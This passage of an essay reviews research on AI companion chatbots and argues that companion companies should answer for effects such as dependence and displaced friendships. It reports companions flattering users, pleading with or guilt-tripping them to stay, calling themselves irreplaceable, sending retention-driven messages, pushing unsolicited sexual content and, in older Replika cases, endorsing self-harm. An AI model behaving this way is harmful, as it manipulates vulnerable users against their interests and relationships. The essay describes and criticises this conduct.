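| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less showed what the researchers call signals of dependency formation. To find out how much the warm design contributed, they calculated a "number needed to harm", a measure from epidemiology of how many people must be exposed to something for one more to be affected. It equals 1 divided by the difference in risk between the exposed and unexposed groups.

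For every 23 people who used a warm model instead of a cold one, one extra person showed the pattern, or about 4 in 100. The reported odds imply that it appeared in roughly 25% of people with a warm model and 21% with a cold one. Real companions combine warmth with personal conversation. When the researchers compared people who had both with people who discussed politics with a cold model, they found one extra person in 11, or about 9 in 100, which implies rates of roughly 27% and 18%.

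"Harm" is a strong word for this pattern, because the researchers classified people only by whether their ratings went up or down, so a slight change counted as much as a large one. Nobody diagnosed the participants with anything, and most of those who showed the pattern with a warm model would probably have shown it with a cold one. The measure is still useful for judging companies because it isolates what a design adds. If a service with a million users had the same effect as the warm, personal condition, about 90,000 more users would show the pattern than if it had the same effect as the cold, political condition.

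#### Why moderate warmth had the strongest effect

The model set at +0.5 was the most engaging and created the most attachment. It also did the most to make people want AI companionship in future. The warmest model, at +1, put some people off. The researchers compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human.

The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Relationship-seeking had risen by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale, and the typical 2025 model was equivalent to a setting of about +0.3. A company that keeps choosing the version people find most engaging will therefore tend to end up near the setting that makes them most attached.

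Participants could easily tell whether the chatbot remembered them, but memory made no significant difference to their attachment or health on most measures. Warm models without memory also gave people a stronger impression of being remembered than cold ones did. Four weeks may be too short to test memory fairly, since users who grieve for a lost companion have often spent years building a shared history.

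The trial has other limits. The researchers paid participants to attend, which removes much of the choice that matters in dependence, and sampled the general population instead of people who had sought out a companion. Sadness at the end of a week of conversations is also a mild kind of wanting, like the sadness many people feel when a holiday ends.

The steering vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its warmth. Across the widest range of settings the researchers tested, the sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89%. Some of the attachment may therefore be a response to flattery.

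### Whether companions take time from other people

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. They asked how intensively participants used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how much they confided in them.

People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later. They also confided in the chatbots more and used them more for companionship, though many had not originally come for company. This continued use was associated with slightly lower well-being.

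The researchers then tested whether less time with other people explained the association. People whose use was one standard deviation more intensive at follow-up spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. Each additional standard deviation of in-person time was associated with well-being about 0.14 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two gives an indirect association of about −0.02. Someone who went from average use to the top sixth of users would be expected to lose a fiftieth of a standard deviation of well-being by this route, which is too little to notice.

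On Zhang and colleagues' estimates, lower in-person contact explains about a quarter of the link between intensive chatbot use and well-being, which doesn't support their conclusion that it is the main explanation. After they accounted for in-person contact, an association of −0.06 remained, three times the size of the indirect association through in-person contact. The remaining association was no longer statistically significant, but that does not show it is zero.

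It is also unclear which came first. The researchers asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, so they cannot show that it fell. A man who loses his job may see fewer people, feel worse and talk to Character.AI more, all because he lost his job. The analysis adjusted for earlier well-being, age, gender and relationship status, but not for events like this during the year.

Attrition adds to the uncertainty. Almost 63% of the original participants did not return, largely because they had left the recruitment website. Those who did return had started with lower well-being and less intensive use, and were more likely to be single. The researchers applied a statistical correction for these differences, but it is only as good as their model of who returns. For example, the study could have missed former users who were happier after finding a partner, or people whose lives had become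 much worse, if they had also stopped answering online surveys.

#### What happened when people gave up AI

Randomly assigning people to give up AI avoids most of these problems. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Half gave up AI assistants for two weeks and half for one day, with a browser extension blocking 36 services.

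Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person, by 0.18. They worked about as much as before. Their general well-being and mood did not change significantly, so this is another case in which the three outcomes did not change together. Two weeks after the experiment ended, they were still less lonely, though only 442 participants answered that survey.

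These people were not using ChatGPT as a companion. Most of them (84%) used it most often to get things done, and only about 3% of the group's conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Some said that without AI they had asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues. An assistant can evidently displace small, useful conversations without simulating affection.

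Taking part in the study probably affected the results. Participants knew they had given up AI and may have tried to fill the time. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26% against 14%). The researchers also accepted only people willing to stop for $40 a week, which would have excluded many of the people most attached to a chatbot. Even so, this is the best evidence that AI use can reduce contact between people. No participant gave up a companion app, so the study cannot show whether companions displace more or less contact than assistants do.

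#### When time with friends stays the same but feels worse

An AI companion can affect friendships without taking any time from them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had Americans discuss personal problems with a chatbot every other day for three weeks. Some used a sycophantic chatbot, some a neutral one that set out several perspectives, and some a challenging one. The 1,364 participants also included a group with no chatbot.

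People with the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with others as people with the neutral one, but rated those interactions as less satisfying (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). This is likely because they could compare those interactions with their chatbot conversations. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, while participants in the neutral group felt noticeably better understood by people.

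The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had planned the measure as exploratory. If the difference lasts, though, people may put less effort into friendships that seem less rewarding, which would later lead to social displacement. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots. About 55% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

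Shi and Fang (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, describe a study conducted with OpenAI in which people talked to an AI about personal issues for five minutes a day. After 28 days, their preference for seeking support from humans had fallen by 10.3%, and their preference for AI had risen by 11.6%. Shi and Fang argue that many people first receive support from an AI while doing another task, find it better than they expected, and come back for more. These figures measure stated preferences, and people who say they would rather confide in an AI may still go to their sister when something serious happens.

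Some companions compete with other people more openly. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reports interviews with users whose companions told them they were needed and described the relationship as irreplaceable. One woman's companion kept asking her to reassure him of her love. After another interviewee's parents objected to her going to a concert, her companion suggested that they might not understand how precious the experience was to her. A friend might have said the same, but might also have known her parents, and would not have been a product whose maker had a commercial interest in her continuing the conversation.

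### The MIT and OpenAI studies

In 2025 the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI together published a trial and a study of ChatGPT usage. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, in which 981 American adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

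On average, participants finished slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Holidays or the season can affect both, and the trial had no group without a chatbot to compare with, so either change might have happened anyway.

The most widely reported finding is that people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. The trial did not randomise how long people used it, however. Participants chose how far to exceed five minutes a day, and those who were becoming lonelier may have chosen to talk more. The range of use was also narrow, with an average of 5.3 minutes a day and a maximum of 28, while Character.AI's users reportedly average 75. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who spend their evenings with a companion, since few participants did so.

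In randomised comparisons that adjusted for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that people using either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people using text, and the engaging voice did no worse than the neutral one. But the voices led people to talk for longer, 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice compared with 4.4 by text. Longer use was associated with worse outcomes, so adjusting for time may hide part of any harm the voices did.

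Discussing personal topics left people slightly lonelier, but less dependent on the chatbot, than choosing their own topics. Kirk and colleagues found that personal conversation increased people's reliance compared with conversation about politics. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the comparisons differ and people who choose their own topics can also talk about themselves. Together, the results suggest that personal conversation is not harmful in itself.

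In the usage study, a small number of people accounted for most of the emotional use. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran automated checks on more than 3 million conversations for signs such as affection or seeking support. Most of the about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode showed any given sign rarely or never. The top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few users showed them in more than half of their conversations. People who called ChatGPT a friend showed more of these signs.

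Phang and colleagues also reanalysed the trial by level of use and found the clearest declines in socialising and increases in dependence among the heaviest users. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study, so both papers describe people willing to keep up a daily task for a month. In their joint summary, MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, the researchers warn that overall averages may conceal effects on the small group who use ChatGPT emotionally. OpenAI is one of the few organisations that can identify these users.

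### Evidence that companions help

Companions can relieve loneliness, at least for a while. In the 2024 paper by De Freitas and colleagues, participants spent 15 minutes on one of several activities and rated their loneliness before and after. The table gives their average ratings out of 100.

| Activity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to an AI companion | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a human stranger online | 38.4 | 31.3 |
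| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The companion helped about as much as the stranger did, while the change for YouTube was too small to be statistically significant. Each of these groups had only 37 to 58 people after the researchers excluded half of the original sample, mostly over a confusing question. The findings held when they put those people back in.

The researchers then ran a week-long experiment in which one group talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day and a control group only reported how lonely they were. Loneliness fell after every day's conversation, by about 6 points on average. But the companion group's loneliness before the conversations averaged 36.6, compared with roughly 36 in the control group, so the relief had apparently worn off by the next day.

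A third experiment is more favourable to companion companies. GPT-4 reduced people's loneliness by 8.7 points when instructed to act as a caring companion, but by only 2.1 when instructed to act as an unemotional assistant. Most of the difference seemed to come from whether people felt heard. A company that removed all warmth from its companion to prevent dependence would therefore remove much of what lonely users come for. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that warm models gave people's mood a larger boost immediately after a conversation, though that advantage faded over the month.

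A 15-minute conversation with a stranger is a weak test of human company. De Freitas cites a study in which texting a randomly chosen peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting an AI companion every day. The comparison somewhat favoured the humans, because the peers had met briefly in person and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. De Freitas also cites a six-week study of college students in which emotional and general well-being improved among those with a wellness companion, relative to those without one.

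A three-week trial of Replika found neither benefit nor harm overall. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 adults to talk to Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. The trial was small and could easily have missed effects the size of those in the larger studies. Word games were a good control because they also gave people something to do each day.

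Guingrich and Graziano found that people who wanted company more tended to see Replika as more human, and that these people reported that it had affected their relationships more. Their measure counted both helpful and harmful effects, so the finding shows who is likely to be affected but not whether the effect is good.

Users' own accounts can be much more dramatic than these averages. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* describes interviews with people who lost their companions when the app Soulmate closed in 2023. Many had turned to it after a bereavement or a period of isolation, and some were autistic. They knew the companion was not a person, but found it a more satisfying friend than any they had met. Other researchers examined nearly 600 posts from a Replika forum and found many users who credited the app with supporting them through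 mental illness. Kirk and colleagues cite a survey of student Replika users by Maples and colleagues as evidence that companions can reduce suicidal thoughts.

These reports deserve weight because people who say a companion got them through the worst month of their life know things about that month that no questionnaire would capture, and four-week trials of the general public include few such people. But users who felt helped are more likely to stay on a forum and answer a survey, and nobody can say how they would have fared without the app. The same Replika posts also included cases of the companion endorsing self-harm or suicide, though these dated from 2021 or earlier, when the technology was much cruder.

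### Why the results differ

Researchers who seem to disagree about companions have often measured different things against different alternatives.

| Study | Length | Compared with | Loneliness | Contact with people | Wider well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 7 days | no chatbot | lower just after chatting | not a main outcome | not a main outcome |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 21 days | word games | no clear difference | no clear difference in relationships | not a main outcome |
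| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | a colder chatbot | no clear difference in a combined score | included in the same score | no clear difference |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | lighter users | higher | lower | not a main outcome |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks without AI | 1 day without AI | lower without AI | higher without AI | no clear difference |
| Zhang and colleagues | about 12 months | lighter users | part of well-being | lower | slightly lower |

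The timing of the questions explains much of the disagreement. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt right after they finished talking, when a pleasant conversation has its greatest effect. Kirk and colleagues found a similar lift in mood at that point, but no benefit at the end of the month.

The choice of comparison matters as much. Almost any friendly activity looks good compared with doing nothing. Comparing warm and cold chatbots shows the effect of warmth, but it would show no difference if both versions helped or harmed people equally. Comparisons of heavy and light users also reflect every other difference between the two groups, including whatever led some people to use the chatbot heavily.

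Most trial participants had not sought out a companion, so they may have had less to gain or lose than an isolated person who chose one. Companion users also vary a good deal. In an MIT survey of 404 regular users, reported by Scientific American, only 12% said they were drawn to the apps to cope with loneliness, and 15% used them every day.

AI companions relieve loneliness for hours, which is worth a great deal to some people, but there is little evidence that weeks of ordinary use make the average adult's life better or worse. Designing a chatbot to seek a relationship makes people more attached to it without improving their health. This is the best-supported finding for holding companies to account, because companies choose how their chatbots are designed. Heavy use is associated with seeing less of other people, but it is unknown how much of that the companion causes. Researchers could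 find out by randomly assigning some committed users of a companion app to give it up for several months, but none of the studies described here did that.

### Adolescents

Kirk and colleagues, Fang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Guingrich and Graziano all studied only adults. Most American teenagers have tried an AI companion, but these trials and surveys provide no direct evidence of how companions affect teenagers.

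AI companions could help or harm teenagers more than adults. Teenagers are still learning how to make friends, settle quarrels and cope with rejection, so time away from other people may harm them more than it would a 40-year-old with established friendships. But they have less freedom to choose who they spend time with. A gay teenager in a hostile town may have nobody safe to confide in until he leaves home, and an AI companion could matter more to him than to almost any adult.

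Individual tragedies have drawn attention to the question. Sewell Setzer III, a teenager in Florida, died by suicide after talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, and his mother sued the company. A case like this can show that a product was dangerous for one child, but not how often the product harms teenagers or how many it helps.

A company therefore can't cite the small average effects among adults as evidence that its companion is safe for a 14-year-old, and critics can't assume that every teenager who uses one is losing friends. Giving relationship-seeking chatbots to children who don't already have them, to study the effects, would be hard to justify. Asking teenagers who already use a companion to stop for a few weeks, as Zhao and colleagues did with adult ChatGPT users, would raise fewer objections, provided someone looked after those who found it hard.

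## The argument that companies should answer for these effects

Experiments can show that a warmer design makes people more attached to a companion. They cannot show that the company owes anyone an explanation for it, because that also depends on a moral claim. The case for accountability has five premises:

1. The company shapes the relationship between the user and the companion.
2. The company can foresee that its choices will affect users' judgement, their dependence on the companion and their ties with other people.
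3. The company alone holds the data that would reveal these effects and the power to change the design.
4. The company profits from the effects.
5. Anyone who meets these four conditions owes an answer for the effects, and a remedy for any harm they could reasonably have avoided.

The first four premises are empirical, so evidence could show that they are false for a particular company. The fifth is moral, but evidence matters to it too, because only comparing designs can show whether a company could have avoided a harm.

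*Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026), a philosophy paper, reaches a similar conclusion from fewer premises. It argues that a firm has obligations to users because the firm designed the system that produces their reliance, knows it will do so, and benefits from that reliance. On this view, the obligations don't depend on whether the companion has a mind.

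Explaining a product's effects is a lighter burden for a company than remedying them. A restaurant must admit hygiene inspectors even if nobody has fallen ill, and an AI companion company could likewise owe an explanation before anyone has proved harm. A remedy, such as compensation or a redesign, requires evidence that the product harmed people and that a feasible alternative would not have. Several of the objections below count against requiring a remedy but not against requiring an explanation.

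### Novels, games and pets

One objection to holding companies accountable is that users bring the attachment themselves and the company only supplies something to be attached to. People also grieve for characters in novels, spend years in online games and love their dogs, and nobody expects a novelist to answer for a reader's grief.

A companion company can observe a user's relationship with the companion and change it while it is going on. A novelist, by contrast, can't watch which paragraph keeps a particular reader awake and rewrite the book before the next evening. A dog's needs are real, and no company adjusts them to raise revenue. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power* compares the companion to an adviser who follows a firm's playbook. It argues that the firm's responsibility is in one respect more direct when the adviser is an AI, because a human adviser could refuse or resign,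 while a companion acts only within the limits the company sets.

Online games are a closer comparison, because their makers also track players and adjust the product to keep them playing. Gambling machines are another, and *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) cites Natasha Schüll's research on how their design can keep people playing compulsively. These comparisons suggest that anyone who adjusts a product in this way, including companion companies, should have to explain its effects on people.

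### Whether users' troubles came first

Companies can also point out that serious harm seems to affect a small number of people, many of whom were already ill, bereaved or isolated. The companies did not cause those troubles and cannot easily predict which of their millions of users will get worse.

The point about causes is partly right, since nobody knows how many people became ill because of a chatbot. But a company that knows its users are vulnerable can foresee more harm. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, draws on a Harvard case study of Replika. The company's own research had found that its heavy users tended to be struggling with problems like bipolar disorder, trauma, terminal illness or divorce. Replika considered becoming a mental health app but decided against it. Its founder, Kuyda, spoke of the "health and PR risks of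 catering to people on the edge", and asked what would happen if one of them came to the app and harmed themselves.

Replika still had vulnerable users even though the company chose not to sell it as a mental health product. Muldoon and Parke reproduce Replika advertisements from 2022 and 2025, and say the company's marketing explicitly targeted lonely men and people who had experienced childhood trauma. A company that seeks out vulnerable customers cannot claim that it attracted them by chance.

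A company owes a remedy only for the harm its design added. A bar owner is to blame for sending over free drinks when an alcoholic regular gets up to leave, though not for the man's alcoholism. If someone would have been just as depressed without the companion, the company has nothing to compensate.

How much a company can foresee also depends on the effect. Since the GPT-4o episode, any developer can foresee that training on users' approval may produce flattery. There is less evidence that companions displace friendships, so a company's duty there is mainly to find out whether they do.

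### Control and profit

Others hold some of the data and power that this argument attributes to the company "alone". Outside researchers run trials, and users can rewrite a companion's instructions or leave. People interviewed by Lee and colleagues had moved their companions from ChatGPT to Claude, Grok, Gemini or Le Chat, and one had moved theirs to a locally run model. A companion app may also depend on a model that another company controls.

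These powers are limited, however. Some people who moved a companion doubted that its identity would survive the transfer. A user sees only her own conversations and can't know how she would have fared with a different version, while the company can compare thousands of people using each version. The argument therefore requires only the premise that the company holds most of the data and power, and that where two companies share them, each answers for its part.

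There is nothing wrong with earning money from people who come back, as piano teachers do. The duty to answer for a companion's effects doesn't depend on profit, since a charity would also owe an explanation if its free companion turned people against their friends. Profit still matters because it makes the company a poor judge of its own conduct, and because it seems fair that whoever gains from a risky design should bear some of the losses.

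The size of the incentive varies. Muldoon and Parke cite a 2024 estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earned about three cents per hour of use from subscriptions, and that advertising could increase this fivefold. The premise is also more convincing for dependence than for errors of judgement, because dependent users keep paying. The company earns nothing extra when a user misjudges her sister, unless the flattery that misled her also brings her back.

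### Consent

Adults choose to use companions and know they are talking to software. A practising family therapist interviewed by Lee and colleagues described loving a companion "even knowing that he's not human and he doesn't love me back". It would be insulting to tell this therapist they had been fooled.

But someone can understand what a companion is without having agreed to everything the company does with it. In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) take three conditions for valid consent from medical ethics: the person must be capable of deciding, free from control by others, and aware of the relevant facts. Most adults meet all three when they decide whether to try an app. A year later, someone who finds leaving almost unbearable is no longer choosing as freely. A new user also cannot know how a year of nightly conversations will change what she wants. Manzini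 and colleagues therefore doubt that accepting the terms and conditions once is enough, and call for research into how developers can keep respecting users' autonomy over time.

Companies often have not disclosed the facts that matter most, such as whether they kept a particular behaviour because it raised retention. Reminding people that they are talking to an AI does not tell them this, and can even increase trust and self-disclosure, particularly among socially anxious people, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companion*. Muldoon and Parke use the philosopher Tamar Gendler's idea of an "alief", an automatic response that conflicts with what a person believes, to explain why knowing that a companion is an AI offers so little protection. For example, someone watching a horror film may flinch even though she knows that nobody is in danger.

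Consent also covers only some risks. A skier accepts the risk of falling but not the risk of a badly maintained lift. Similarly, a user may accept that she could grow attached to a companion without accepting manipulation that the company could have removed without making her worse off. She also cannot consent for other people who are affected, such as a sister she stops visiting.

Consent defeats some claims. If a man chooses a possessive character, knows how the company makes money from it and later regrets the hours he spent, the company probably owes him no compensation. But the company should still be able to explain to an outside body why the character behaves as it does.

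### People who have nobody else

Someone who is housebound or whose family has rejected them may have only an AI companion to talk to about their day. Critics with plenty of friends can easily undervalue this. About half of the 13 people Lee and colleagues interviewed described past trauma, and eight volunteered that they were autistic or had ADHD. Many felt that AI met emotional needs that the people around them did not.

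This is a strong reason not to ban companions, but it also increases the company's responsibility. People with only one source of comfort are the least able to cope if it manipulates them or disappears. Manzini and colleagues argue that when people come to rely on an assistant for essential needs, including love and companionship, its developers should commit to those needs. That means learning from users what they need, working with experts, and protecting people from harm if the service has to close. Developers who are not competent to meet such needs should not build products for them.

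The comfort a companion provides also doesn't justify every part of its design. A lonely man may get through the winter because his companion is warm and always available, but having it plead with him to stay when he says goodnight doesn't help him do so.

### Colder companions and unmoderated ones

A company that fears blame may make its companion bland or have it refuse to talk to anyone in distress. Attached users might then move to products with fewer safeguards. Lee and colleagues found signs of both. Some interviewees believed that ChatGPT's safety rules existed to protect the company from liability, and some praised Grok for its lack of guardrails. Disruptions from safety rules rarely ended a relationship, so Lee and colleagues question whether restricting access to companionship is reasonable. Their interviewees were unusually committed, though, so the study cannot show how many ordinary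 users would leave.

Whether accountability makes companions colder depends on what companies have to answer for. If they answer only for scandals, their safest policy is to make the companion as distant as possible. That policy becomes riskier if they must also answer for the distress that abrupt changes and cold refusals cause.

Some of the conflict will remain. A company can remove guilt-tripping without making its companion less kind, but Kirk and colleagues found in a trial that warmth itself makes people more attached. Some people will also run open models on their own computers, so no company can be asked to explain their conversations. This limits what accountability can achieve, but it isn't a reason to exempt the companies that serve almost everyone else.

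### Paternalism

An evening with an AI companion is not obviously worse for someone than an evening with relatives they find dull. An official who decides which relationships are good for people will impose their own view on some who have already suffered from such judgements. Governments have a poor record of making these judgements. Some American states banned interracial marriage until the Supreme Court stopped them in 1967.

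One way to avoid this is to judge a companion by the user's own standards, as Kleinberg and colleagues do when they put a person's considered preferences ahead of their impulses. Knox and colleagues illustrate the conflict between the two with the example of handing a cigarette to someone who craves one but also wants to quit. A company that helps users keep to limits they have set themselves isn't imposing its values on them.

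An outside body can also set only minimum standards. Manzini and colleagues call a relationship appropriate if it is not inappropriate, which leaves people free to decide what sort of relationship with an AI they want, if any.

Even without outside judgement, a company decides what a relationship should be like whenever it chooses between two versions of a companion, and it does so in private with money at stake. *AI Companions and Family Law* observes that the law already intervenes in abusive and neglectful relationships, and often has to correct an imbalance of power to do so. This supports scrutiny of the company, which is the more powerful party in this case.

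A harder case is when a well-informed user endorses her relationship with an AI companion on reflection, but an outside body still thinks it is bad for her. Unless she is in acute danger or someone else is being harmed, the outside body should not interfere with the relationship and should ask only whether the company was honest and made it easy to leave.

### The charge of exploitation

Muldoon and Parke argue that companions can exploit loneliness, a harsher charge than any of the five premises. Their term "cruel companionship" adapts the theorist Lauren Berlant's "cruel optimism", an attachment to something that promises happiness but hinders it.

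Muldoon and Parke describe three mechanisms. The companion rewards users for confiding in it until they rely on it to manage their feelings. The developer can change the companion at will, while only the user can be hurt. Users who get used to a companion that demands nothing may stop developing the skills that human relationships require. Because developers earn money from continued use, they can profit from prolonging the loneliness they claim to relieve, which Muldoon and Parke call the "engagement-wellbeing paradox". They add that many companions draw on stereotypes of women and Asian people as caring and docile, which makes one-sided devotion seem natural and may shape what users expect from real partners.

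Some of Muldoon and Parke's evidence is troubling. They cite a study of Google Play reviews of Replika, in which Namvarpour and colleagues found roughly 800 reports of companions introducing unsolicited sexual content and ignoring commands to stop. The claim that companions deepen loneliness has much weaker support, since trials lasting a few weeks have found little average effect. Muldoon and Parke concede that not every user is affected, and present cruel companionship as a structural feature of the apps, not a description of particular people. They also exclude general-purpose assistants, which most people who use AI for company rely on.

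The theory has particular difficulty with contented users. If a woman says her AI companion makes her happy, proponents of the theory can treat her happiness as part of the attachment that is holding her back. It is then hard to see what she could say that would count against the theory.

Many people in these relationships reject such descriptions. Members of the communities that Lee and colleagues studied preferred not to be called "users" because they felt the word belittled their experiences. Five of the 13 interviewees had human partners, and nearly all of those partners knew about the AI relationship. One man said his wife liked how happy it made him. Others said talking to a companion helped them be more sociable or emotionally available to people. The interviewees were volunteers from supportive communities, so they are not typical, but their experiences show that a companion does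 not have to replace other people.

They also don't refute the charge of exploitation, because people can be exploited and still benefit. A landlord who charges a desperate family triple the usual rent exploits them, even though they are better off than they would be on the street. Similarly, a company could use a lonely man's attachment to his AI companion to overcharge him while improving his life.

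People who refuse to be called victims do not necessarily side with the companies. Lee and colleagues' interviewees criticised unexplained updates and felt that their concerns did not matter to the companies. Like critics of the industry, these users want companies to be held accountable, but for damaging the bond rather than for creating it.

### Three grounds for the duty

The moral premise could rest on any of three grounds, which differ in what they ask of a company.

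| Ground | A company fails if it ... | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding foreseeable harm | causes harm that it could have foreseen and avoided | many effects are small, delayed or hard to trace |
| Loyalty | puts its own interests before those of people who trust it | people disagree about what users' best interests are |
| Appropriateness | offers a relationship that falls below minimum standards | the standards come from relationships between humans |

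#### Avoiding foreseeable harm

Everyone has a duty to avoid causing foreseeable harm, so this argument for accountability does not depend on any special trust between the user and the company. It applies equally to ChatGPT and Replika. But it gives little reason to hold a company accountable for manipulating someone who ends up no worse off.

#### Loyalty

A duty of loyalty can explain what is wrong in that case. The law imposes this duty on fiduciaries, such as lawyers and doctors, who must put a client's interests before their own. *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (Balkin, 2015) extended the idea to online businesses. *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (Balkin, 2020) bases the duty on the fact that people depend on the companies that collect their data and are vulnerable to them. Balkin and Zittrain add that these companies, like older fiduciaries, can monitor us much better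 than we can monitor them.

Richards and Hartzog (2020), in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, argue that companies should have a duty not to design digital tools or process data in ways that conflict with the best interests of people who trust them. The duty extends only as far as people have exposed themselves to the company. They think asking for consent cannot replace this duty, because companies can use design and data to manufacture people's choices.

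Khan and Pozen (2019) are the best-known critics of applying this idea to online platforms. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, they make four main objections, using Facebook as their example. Some of these may apply better to AI companions than others.

Facebook's directors already owe duties to shareholders, and what is good for users is often bad for shareholders. Khan and Pozen doubt that a company whose only paying customers are advertisers could put users first. The conflict is milder for a companion funded by subscriptions, unless the company profits from making people reluctant to leave. Tuch (2020), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replies that the law of Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, requires directors to obey the company's legal obligations even when breaking them would be more profitable. Tuch also argues that self-interest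 is a reason to impose fiduciary duties, because they are most valuable where a company would otherwise be tempted to serve itself. This is a persuasive reply about law, but it does not show that a company would be loyal without a legal duty.

Khan and Pozen also point out that Facebook offers a communications network, not the individual judgement of a doctor or lawyer. A network also does not need its users' secrets to work. Companions are closer to doctors and lawyers in both respects, because they give individual responses, often including advice, and would work poorly if they knew nothing about the user. However, they lack a professional's training and code of conduct.

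A lawyer's clients understand the basic terms of the relationship, but in surveys that Khan and Pozen cite, over two thirds of Facebook's users did not know that the company classified their interests. Users of AI companions know roughly what they are buying, but they probably don't know how the company chooses between versions of the companion.

Their most fundamental objection is that the harm comes from Facebook's business model and market dominance, so focusing on loyalty could distract lawmakers from changing either. This applies to AI companions too. If advertising makes every extra minute profitable, a general promise of loyalty may achieve less than a rule against advertising in intimate conversations.

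A duty of loyalty suits AI companion companies better than it suits Facebook, because companion companies openly invite trust. Claypool quotes the opening of Replika's website, which describes a companion that is "Always on your side". Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, argues that the way an AI speaks and presents itself can create a fiduciary duty for the company that deployed it. For assistants more generally, *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) says that developers should not let their interest in engagement or retention lead to designs that put users' welfare second.

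But loyalty needs limits, because a companion that always took the user's side would be sycophantic. Serving the user's best interests avoids that, but someone has to decide what those interests are. In *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty*, Hartzog and Richards (2022) respond to the criticism that loyalty is vague by proposing specific rules for five contexts, including personalisation and attempts to influence people.

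#### Appropriateness

Manzini and colleagues ask what makes human relationships appropriate, and draw on four values. A relationship should generally benefit the people in it, so there is a case against one whose burdens consistently outweigh its benefits. It should leave them room to grow, which a companion that always agrees may not do. It should respect their autonomy. When one party depends on the other, the stronger party should show care by attending to the weaker one's needs.

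Based on these values, they recommend that developers not intentionally design assistants to create emotional dependence, for example by making users believe that the assistant missed them. They consider this especially important when assistants interact with more vulnerable groups, such as the recently bereaved. They also recommend that developers test for unintended dependence.

Manzini and colleagues also identify a reason why users need outside help. In human relationships, people restrain each other by showing anger or disappointment, or by withdrawing their trust. These sanctions do not work on an AI, because it has no feelings to hurt. The law professor Clare Huntington writes in Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* that people feel they are in a relationship with a chatbot but are "actually in a relationship with a tech company". Sanctions could affect the company, but a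 single disappointed user can seldom impose them.

Manzini and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of reasoning from human relationships. An AI may simulate care without feeling any, the four values they use come from Western philosophy, and some people want a companion because it is not like a human. The four values are therefore better as questions for a company than as a test every companion must pass.

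### A widower who sees his friends less

Suppose a 68-year-old man began using a companion app soon after his wife died two years ago. He talks to the companion every evening and is content. He used to play cards with friends every Thursday but now plays about once a month. He says the games had become dull. On Thursday afternoons the companion often writes that it is looking forward to their evening. The company kept these messages because they raised retention.

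The argument from foreseeable harm depends on whether he is worse off than he would have been without the companion or with a better one. Without it, he might have played more cards, or he might have sat at home alone. A version that sent no messages might have let him have both the companion and the card games. Any harm could also come later, if he falls ill and has fewer people to call. Nobody can settle this for one man, but the company could switch the messages off for a random group of users and ask whether they go out more. If it has never checked, it owes an explanation, but it owes a remedy only if the messages made people like him worse off.

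The company fails the test of loyalty even if he has lost nothing, because it kept the messages for its own benefit without asking whether they served him. If it had found that users welcomed the messages and saw their friends just as often, it could have kept them without being disloyal and still made money. Loyalty does not require the company to press him about cards, since under Richards and Hartzog's limit its duty covers what he has entrusted to it, not his whole social life.

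On appropriateness, he clearly benefits from the relationship, but the company began it when he was recently bereaved and should have taken particular care not to make him dependent. His autonomy depends on whether he could stop if he wanted to, and whether he stays in on Thursdays because he believes the companion would be disappointed. Manzini and colleagues say that a relationship which benefits a user may still be inappropriate if it leads him to neglect loved ones who materially depend on him. That would apply if he had stopped driving his brother to hospital appointments. It would not apply to the card players, who may miss him but don't materially depend on him.

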